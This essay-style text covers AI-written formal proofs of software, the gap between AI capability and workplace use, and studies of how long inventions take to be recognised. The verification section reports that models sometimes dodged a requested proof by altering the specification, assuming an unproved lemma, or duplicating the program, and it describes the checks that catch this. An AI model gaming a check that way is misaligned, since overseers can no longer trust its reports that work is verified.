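Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for an operating system kernel, but the work took about 20 person-years, and most software firms sensibly kept relying on tests. In 2026 language models began to write large proofs in days or weeks. A computer can check each proof, so a model can fail many times without doing harm.

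### Specification, program and proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, divides a verified program into three parts. The specification states precisely what the program must do, the implementation is the program itself, and the proof shows that the implementation meets the specification.

Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The obvious requirement is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. But a function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

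| Requirement | Outputs it allows for the input 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list, and many others |
| In order, the same length as the input, and using only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1, and several others |
| In order, with each number appearing as often as in the input | 1, 2, 3 only |

One program that meets the last specification takes the input numbers one at a time. It inserts each into a new list, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there isn't one. The proof goes like this:

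1. The new list starts empty, so it starts in order.
2. Suppose the list is in order before an insertion. No number before the insertion point is larger than the new number, and every number after it is larger, so the list is still in order afterwards.
3. Each insertion adds one copy of one input number and removes nothing. When the input runs out, every number appears as often as it did in the input.

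This covers lists of any length. Tests can't, because even a list of ten 32-bit numbers has about 10⁹⁶ possible values.

To have a computer check the proof, someone must write it in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A small part of the assistant, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic, so users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one such bug, which a malicious program could have used to get a false theorem accepted, though the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs was not affected (Lean, 2026).

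### What seL4 cost

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. The seL4 project completed the proof that its kernel was correct on 29 July 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had 200,000 lines. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of C took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of effort.

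Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, much less than the proof. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, but not the start-up code or 600 lines of assembly code. The proof also depended on the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, working correctly. Student projects and other early uses of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144.

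About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, so the team thought a similar kernel would need only 6. Even that was too much for most companies. Kleppmann's explanation is that they expected bugs to cost less than proofs, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

Suppose a company has a program of 100,000 lines and a person-year costs $150,000. At seL4's rate, a proof would take 230 person-years and cost $34.5 million. If the program's bugs would do $20 million of damage over its lifetime, and the company bears a tenth of that while its users bear the rest, the proof would save the company only $2 million. At the lower rate the team hoped for, the proof would cost about $10 million. The company and its users together would then come out ahead, but the company alone would still lose money.

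### Why a strict checker suits a language model

Proof assistants reject arguments that any mathematician would accept, because they don't fill in even obvious gaps. This made proofs exhausting to write. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's.

The same strictness is an advantage for a language model. Models often write convincing nonsense, which is dangerous when a person has to spot the mistake, but the checker rejects a faulty proof and the model tries again. This is the cost inversion in Kleppmann's December 2025 argument.

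The checker also identifies the rare attempt that works, so nobody has to read the others. But its error messages help more than repeated guessing does. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 programs with correct specifications and asked for the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 10.5 percent in one attempt and 20.5 percent when given ten independent attempts. When it could see the checker's error messages and repair its last proof, it reached 48.5 percent after ten rounds.

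Kleppmann expected verification to become fully automatic within a few years. He thought the limit would then be culture rather than technology, because people would take time to realise that verification had become practical.

### What models proved in 2026

On the full *VeriContest* benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.5 percent in one attempt. It wrote correct specifications for 57.2 percent and correct proofs for 13.8 percent, and it got all three right for 6.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs for 12.5 percent.

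Two months later, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reported far better results with the same Claude model. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) in the core of Iris, a large library for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. Working as an agent, the model could read the surrounding files, write a proof, receive the exact point of failure and try again up to 30 times. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79 percent of them on the first attempt.

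The two tests used different kinds of proof, so the difference in scores does not come only from the method. Still, the difference suggests that a single attempt without tools greatly understates what a model can prove. The agent may also have benefited from remembering the original Iris proofs, which are public, but Kan and colleagues say that most of the new proofs differ from the published ones. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although Rocq versions of that material existed.

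Writing the statements to prove is a large part of the work, and in both tests people had already done it. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must remain true after every operation.

Other experiments covered more of the job. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a compiler in about four days. The post's author, who had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand, pointed Claude to that earlier proof, chose what to work on next and occasionally explained an argument in English, but wrote no proof code.

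Companies then applied the method to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs totaled 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the code of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and more than six million lines of Lean.

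| Proof | Year | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | 2005 | 42,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 2009 | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| One stage of the CertiRocq compiler | 2026 | 7,800 | 4 days |
| Signal protocol | 2026 | over 6 million | 4 weeks |

The line counts don't measure difficulty, because models tend to write longer proofs than people do. The times for 2026 are calendar times and leave out the cost of computing.

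Some of the new proofs also rely on fewer assumptions. The security firms Zellic and V12 verified a complete Linux program in the form the processor runs. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that nobody then has to trust the compiler, whereas seL4's users had to.

### A verified program with two bugs

Many programs use the compression library zlib. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean and prove it correct. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 AI sessions over two months. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original data exactly.

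By itself, this theorem is as incomplete as the first sorting specification. A program that leaves the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the new version also passed zlib's existing tests. Those tests provide evidence on both points, but not proof.

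Another programmer then removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code and had an AI agent attack it with malformed files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code in 105 million runs, although the original zlib has had such errors for decades. The agent did find one bug in the unverified part that opens archive files and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte file could trigger either bug.

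### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can't show that the specification is what people wanted. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is on 500 real issues reported by users of Python software. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests for 85 percent of the issues. The researchers then searched for inputs on which these passing fixes behaved differently from the accepted ones, and only 58 percent passed this check.

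When the model received a correct formal specification and a verifier, its score on the hidden tests rose to 95 percent. About 3 points of that gain came from learning which functions to change. Nearly all of these fixes also came with a valid proof. Specifications in carefully structured English were less effective. With them, 98 percent of fixes passed the tests, but only 80 percent survived the search for differences.

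The model did no better when it had to write its own specification than when it had none. In a separate test, only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour, like the sorting specification that allows 1, 1, 1.

Kleppmann answers that writing a specification is still far easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura adds that a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. A slow sorting program, for example, could try every possible order until it found the right one. People can also test specifications. In the Signal project, experts reviewed every specification, and the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. The system proved both faulty versions insecure, so the specifications were strict enough to exclude at least those mistakes.

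These answers are convincing for an encryption protocol with a team of experts behind it, but less so for a small company that asks a model to write the program, the specification and the proof.

Models also sometimes avoid the proof they were asked to write. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Arnaud Spiwack had a model write a small program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and prove the program correct. The model sometimes changed the specification or assumed a lemma instead of proving it. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. Software can catch the simpler cases, and Kan and colleagues' system rejected any proof that altered its target or left a step unproved. To catch the others, Spiwack recommends keeping the most important statements in a separate place, where a person will notice changes.

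### Requirements nobody can write down

Some requirements are hard to express formally. Spiwack could specify the core of his program, but he could not usefully specify the parts that read users' commands and files. His specification also did not cover the program's efficiency, so he still had to read the code, and he found much of it slow and badly designed. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use an application. De Moura raises the deeper difficulty that people may disagree about what counts as correct for a voting system or a medical device.

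A large share of ordinary programming work can be formally specified. Ma and colleagues tried to build specifications and proofs for 266 larger Python tasks and succeeded with 242. Most of the failures were tasks that only renamed or moved code, which left no change in behaviour to specify. But the researchers already had a correct fix for each task, which a programmer starting a new project would not have.

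Partial proofs are useful too. Almost every program should avoid writing outside the memory set aside for its data, and proving that it does so doesn't require knowing what its users want. The two bugs in the zlib experiment show the limit of partial proofs, because an attacker can target the part that nobody verified.

### Keeping proofs up to date

When programmers change a program, they may have to repair many of its proofs. Proofs can also fail when the program stays the same. Quentin Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the proving software could not complete the proof, and he had put off the several days of work needed to repair it. He eventually gave the job to an AI agent.

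Maintenance was once among the best reasons not to verify software, but it may become one of the easier problems. Spiwack is sceptical about generating whole programs this way, yet he found models very good at carrying a small change through many proofs. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* goes further and proposes that organisations keep only the specification and regenerate the code whenever requirements change. For now, this would be expensive and require far more complete specifications than most organisations have. It could also leave nobody who understands the result. Spiwack could not follow his own proof file, which had grown to more than 7,000 lines, so he could not tell why some proofs took so long or how to simplify them.

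### Late recognition or a high price

Formal proofs have become much cheaper to produce, but by how much is uncertain. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the cost fell by a factor of about ten thousand. It starts from an old rule of thumb that it takes 40 hours to put one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook into a form a computer can check. If a research paper takes 20 times as long per page, OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow would have needed 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate compares people's working hours with a computer's running time, however. One reader estimated that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that figure, the saving is still about 13-fold. The post adds that formal proofs have also accompanied quite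 a few other mathematical results recently obtained with AI.

Code also takes less effort to produce than it used to, and the drop may be larger than for proofs. The seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Spiwack guesses that his model's proofs took about a hundred times as much computing to generate as the code did. He used up most of his weekly allowances of computing in less than two days, and thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof. This was one small project, but it suggests that firms have good reason not to verify most of their software yet.

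| Date | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ready date | 2009 | Completion of the seL4 proof |
| Cost-change date | about early 2026 for critical code, not yet for most software | Models could write long proofs with little expert help |
| Recognition date | 2026 | Several independent groups committed work to AI-written proofs |
| General use | not yet | Most firms still rely on tests |

For critical code, the recognition lag was therefore a few months at most. By April 2026 a Microsoft group had used models to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures, and start-ups such as Logical Intelligence (2026) were selling the idea to makers of infrastructure software. Amazon and Microsoft were already using Lean to verify security software, so some large customers already valued proofs. But these are specialists, and Kleppmann was mainly concerned with non-specialists.

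The cost of bugs is changing as well, because AI systems can now find and exploit them quickly. In the earlier example, the company would have paid $34.5 million for a proof that saved it $2 million. If proofs became ten times cheaper, it would pay $3.45 million, which is still more than it would save. If AI-assisted attacks also doubled the expected damage, the company's share of that damage would rise to $4 million and the proof would be worth buying. But a company that had decided against a proof a few years earlier would have no obvious reason to reconsider. This could cause the delay Kleppmann expects, though for most companies the price of proofs has not yet fallen far enough to test his prediction.

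## The gap between what AI can do and how people use it at work

By 2026 AI models could do a large share of ordinary office work, but most people used them only lightly. In January OpenAI urged governments to help close this capability overhang. Surveys and experiments suggest that most office workers already know AI could save them time. But many lack permission or training, their employers have not reorganised work around the tools, and on some tasks checking the output uses up the time saved.

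### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To measure use, the company counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Harder questions usually need more of them.

OpenAI compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who pay $20 a month for the same features. The subscriber at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a "power user", used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Power users also used almost three times as many tokens per message, so they must have sent more than twice as many messages, as well as harder ones. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber.

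Among the roughly 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, people in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as people in the lagging ones. The countries with the highest averages included Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, so national wealth does not explain the ranking. The gap between countries was largest in coding. Users in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country.

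Many employees who used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had never tried its more advanced tools. Among those who used it at least once a month, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search.

### What the measure can show

These figures show that some people use ChatGPT much more intensively than others, but not that the others are missing anything valuable. Reasoning tokens are an input, like petrol. The median driver uses far less petrol than a driver at the 95th percentile, but may have no need to drive more.

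The ratio also doesn't track the overhang as OpenAI defines it. If every subscriber doubled their use, they would all be closer to what the tools can do, but the ratio would still be seven. If OpenAI released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow and the ratio would stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and thinks the true gap is larger, because the figures leave out subscribers to its most expensive plan and programmers who use its models in other ways.

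OpenAI also mentions another problem with the country ranking. A $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who pay for it are more likely to have a demanding use for the product. Pakistan's high average may reflect a small group of keen subscribers.

A few days before the report came out, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang by the value people get from AI instead of by how they use it. This definition is better, but OpenAI illustrated it with the same sevenfold figure, which does not measure value. OpenAI's best evidence on value is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work suits AI would probably both use more of these features and save more time, so the features may not have caused the savings.

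OpenAI also sells tools for closing this gap. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs its programme of partnerships with governments. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned that some countries risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse, and announced new programmes for education, health and other public services. OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but the company had little reason to look for evidence that light users were making a sensible choice.

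### Other explanations for light use

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the product is at fault. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he writes that talk of a gap seems like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people want in its present form. He notes that 80 percent of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only 5 percent pay. A better model may not help someone who looks at an empty text box and cannot think what to ask. They may need software designed for their job, which somebody still has to invent.

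If Evans is right, much of the value is not yet available to ordinary users, just as surplus fibre could not bring films to homes without fast connections. His figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they include people who joined late in the year and people who have no use for ChatGPT at work. But programming supports his argument, because programmers began to rely on language models once companies built coding agents.

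The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise organisations instead. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference lecture based on their joint work, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies build products that use the new abilities.
3. Early adopters learn how to work with the products.
4. Organisations change their structure, jobs and rules to suit them.

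Narayanan expects the fourth stage to take decades, as it did when factories changed from steam to electricity, and thinks it has not really started even in software engineering. On this view, a better model does little to speed up the process, because the slow stage depends on people. The comparison with factories may overstate the wait, since an office can change its procedures without replacing a building. Narayanan also accepts that a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, could make his framework a poor guide.

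A third possible reason people use AI lightly is that it makes mistakes. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, the worker spends 5 minutes requesting a draft and 20 minutes checking it. If the draft is useless, the worker still has to write the report by hand. If a fraction *q* of drafts are useless, the average time is 25 + 60*q* minutes, so AI saves time if fewer than 58 percent of drafts are useless. For a report full of figures that someone must trace to their sources, checking might take 45 minutes. The average time is then 50 + 60*q* minutes, and AI saves time only if fewer than one draft in six is useless. The same person could sensibly use AI for the first report and not the second.

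*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, cites research in which checking and correcting the AI's output cancelled out the time saved, especially on complex or specialised tasks. But the study's own results suggest that experience helps. Scientific staff were reserved about Copilot at first but later rated it much more highly for productivity. Their ratings of its output quality changed far less, so they had probably learned which tasks to give it.

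Rare mistakes can matter too if they are expensive. Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that some banks are holding back because they might have to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want.

### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

Economists had a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had been buying computers for years, yet productivity growth had slowed. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this is normal for a technology with many uses, because companies must also redesign procedures, train people and develop new products. Official statistics mostly miss these intangible investments.

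Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. The firm loses 20 units of output over those two years but gains an asset that afterwards brings in 4 units a year, a return of 20 percent.

| Year | Workers serving customers | Workers redesigning procedures | Recorded output | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
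|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In years 1 and 2, the statistics include all 100 workers but leave out the 10 units of new procedures those workers create each year, so recorded productivity is too low. In year 3, the statistics include the 4 extra units of output but not the procedures that help produce them. This makes the return on an investment look like a gain in efficiency, so recorded productivity is too high. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a letter J. If output in year 3 were 110 instead of 104, the other 6 units would be a true gain in efficiency.

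Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment from share prices. When investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, part of the difference may be the value of the procedures and skills it has built up around its computers. After adding this kind of investment related to hardware and software, they calculated that American total factor productivity was higher than the official level by 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent at the end of 2017. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so these estimates are uncertain. The effect of AI was still small in 2017.

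Other economists have proposed that the new technology is less useful than its admirers think, or that the statistics miss the benefits of free digital services. Syverson had earlier found that the missed benefits were too small to explain the slowdown. It is harder to rule out that the technology is less useful, because a firm whose reorganisation fails looks the same as the firm in the table during years 1 and 2. Low productivity is therefore not evidence that gains are coming.

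Some of the early losses are also real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses from 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had total factor productivity about 1.3 percent lower at first. The estimated loss was about 44 percent for businesses that were only just in a position to adopt AI, but the researchers do not apply that figure to better-prepared firms. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, which suggests that production itself was disrupted.

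Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Most of this AI predicted demand or inspected goods, so the results may not apply to chatbots, which an employee can start using without changing a production line.

### Faster tasks, unchanged firms

AI helps with many individual tasks. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to develop products alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises three randomised trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed code changes by 26 percent.

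The gains were not universal. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Willison, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer when they used AI. AI coding tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that an enthusiastic user could have been worse off than someone who ignored the tools.

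Workers who finish a task faster don't necessarily produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how much time AI saved them on particular tasks and how much their output had changed. The correlation between the two was 0.008, practically zero. Both answers were guesses, which weakens any correlation, but some workers had probably used the time they saved for something else.

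Other stages of the work can also delay the result. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up deciding what to do with the code. If coding takes 30 of the 100 days between an idea and a finished product, and AI makes coding three times as fast, the product still takes 80 days.

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and hours had changed no differently for users than for comparable non-users, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent.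 Among users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

This result is compatible with gains in output, because an employer can benefit from faster work without raising anyone's pay. But the gains were probably modest, since Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average time saved at 3 percent in an earlier version of the study.

Executives report even less. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study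 finds*.

National statistics were more encouraging by late 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. Peck also cites data from the economist Torsten Slok showing flat revenue per worker at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

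### How much of the gap is ignorance

In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested whether telling people what AI can do would make them use it. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed workers in 11 Danish occupations. They showed a random group whether experts thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six typical tasks in their job. This moved the workers' beliefs 15 percent closer to the experts'. Two weeks later, the informed workers still held their new beliefs but were no more likely than the others to have used ChatGPT. The main obstacles people reported were employers' restrictions and a need for training.

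Information about how other companies had reorganised their work around AI had a much larger effect. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. The firms were in a three-month online training programme, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Those chosen at random to receive this information found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, but their demand for workers did not change.

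The top tenth of firms had the largest revenue gains, so a typical start-up gained much less than the average. Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent. The Danish workers learned that AI could save time, which many already believed, while the start-ups learned where to use it and their founders had the authority to act on that. An old bank that received the same lessons would still have to change its rules, software and job descriptions.

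The Danish surveys also allow a rough estimate of the gap. In the first, the average worker thought ChatGPT could halve the time spent on about a third of their tasks. If all tasks take equally long, that would save about 17 percent of working time. The later figure of 3 percent is less than a fifth of this. The higher figure is based on workers' own estimates, so the 14-point difference can't be due to workers not realising that AI might help.

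Employers' support accounts for some of the 14 points. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work when their employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93 percent when the employer encouraged use and provided both tools and training. Daily use was 7 percent in the first group and 28 percent in the second. The support may not have caused the whole difference, because employers who are keen on chatbots may attract workers who already want to use them. Even if better support doubled the average time saved, the saving would be only 6 percent. The other 11 points must come from deeper reorganisation, from knowing which tasks to choose, or from savings that workers imagined but would not find in practice. No study has yet measured how much each contributes.

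Executives' forecasts leave the same uncertainty. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. If they are right, most of the sevenfold difference between ChatGPT subscribers has little commercial value. But they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and may not know what it could do for their firms.

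For established companies, the difficulty of reorganising probably explains the largest part of the gap. After meeting other finance chiefs at Davos, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called it "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" and said that companies were waiting for a clear return, clean data and simpler systems (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*).

People were therefore quick to recognize that chatbots were worth using. About a year after ChatGPT's release, half of the Danish workers had used it and 6 percent had a paid subscription. But each better model makes more tasks worth handing over, and people can be slow to notice them. Someone who tried ChatGPT on a spreadsheet in 2023, found mistakes and gave up was probably right at the time. If they haven't tried again, their judgement may now be out of date. OpenAI's figures suggest this could be true of as many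 as one in five Enterprise users for data analysis and one in seven for reasoning, although some of them may not need either.

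## How long recognition takes: what has been measured

Famous cases like Gallager's codes are a poor guide to how long recognition usually takes, because people remember them for their long delays. Several researchers have instead measured delays across hundreds of inventions or millions of scientific papers. Their typical figures range from less than 10 years to about 45, largely because the researchers measured different intervals, none of which is the recognition lag itself.

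### The gap before an invention

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, asked an AI model how much earlier inventors could have produced each of 190 major inventions. Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* describes the method. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to imagine an inventor with a well-equipped workshop of the period and a team of skilled engineers and craftsmen. It then judged when such a team could first have built a working example within five years, under these rules:

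- The team could also invent one missing component, if it was simple. Edison's light bulb depended on a good vacuum pump that Hermann Sprengel demonstrated in 1865. The pump just drops mercury through a glass tube to force out the air, so a team of lamp makers could plausibly have built one themselves.
- The team could learn by trial and error but could not make new scientific discoveries. Nobody could build an electric motor before Oersted observed that a current creates a magnetic field.
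- The working example did not have to be practical or worth its price.

Claude gave two dates for 166 of the 190 inventions. The first was the earliest plausible date, which assumes some luck, and the second was when several independent teams would probably have succeeded. Most of the other 24 were scientific discoveries, such as X-rays, or lucky accidents, such as the purple dye mauve.

Most of the gaps were short, and they shrank over time. Among the 60 inventions made after 1900, no gap was longer than 50 years, and three quarters were 10 years or less. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes this as reassuring and gives the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed by about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A few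 inventions came very late, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

Potter ignored usefulness because he thought it would be much harder to judge what people in the past would have paid for. His list therefore dates the ballpoint pen to 1888, when John Loud invented one, although practical ballpoints did not appear until the 1930s. His gaps end at the ready date, so they measure how quickly somebody builds a new thing and leave out the time other people then take to see its value.

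### New chess programs on old computers

Potter had to rely on a model's judgement, but chess allows an experiment, because a new program can be run at the speed of an old computer. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 a forum user called hippke asked how well a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played on computers from Deep Blue's time.

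In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke simulated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, without using any old machines. Stockfish played 10,000 matches under these limits against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Old benchmarks then showed roughly which year's computers could have examined that many positions in the time allowed.

Kasparov's rating on the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength, was about 2,850. The chess program Stockfish needed a computer that could perform 68 million instructions per second to reach that rating. A 1994 desktop computer with a 486 chip could perform about 70 million, so an ordinary PC with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer beat him. The better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

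The date could be off by up to two years. Stockfish also had a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, though hippke thought this changed the result by less than a year.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) ran the reverse test with Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern server. Rebel 6 drew 18 of its 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest.

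| Program and computer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 PC | 2,415 |
| Rebel 6 on a modern computer | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer | 3,630 |

New hardware alone accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points (23 percent) between the first row and the last, and better software accounts for the other 77 percent. Over ten years rather than 25, the split was about even. Faster hardware brings diminishing returns in chess, so software's share grows as the period gets longer.

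This is a hardware overhang, but nobody was overlooking anything valuable. Chess programmers badly wanted to beat the world champion, and IBM paid for a supercomputer to do it. The three-year gap existed because people had yet to think of the many small improvements that produced Stockfish.

Some of that knowledge was also out of reach in 1994 because producing it required later computers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had offered prizes for experiments like these, raised the problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. Programmers had used large computers to work out endgames completely and to learn from huge numbers of games. A reader gave a more extreme example, the Go program KataGo. It can play better on a single processor core than older programs on large clusters, but only because its neural network has already been trained on modern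 hardware.

Another reader thought chess was a poor guide to AI in general because chess programs improved through many small tricks, while in other problems a single paper can make an enormous difference. A ten-year software advantage in chess therefore gives little idea of how large the advantage might be elsewhere.

### Papers that nobody cited

A sleeping beauty is a scientific paper that other researchers ignore for years and then cite heavily. Most early studies looked for sleeping beauties with fixed thresholds, such as one or two citations in the first years and at least 100 later. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites one such study, by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, which found 1.3 cases per 10,000 papers.

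Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds and gave each of 22 million papers a score. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. The score, *B*, measures how far the paper stayed below that line on the way up:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. The division gives less weight to years in which the paper was already cited often.

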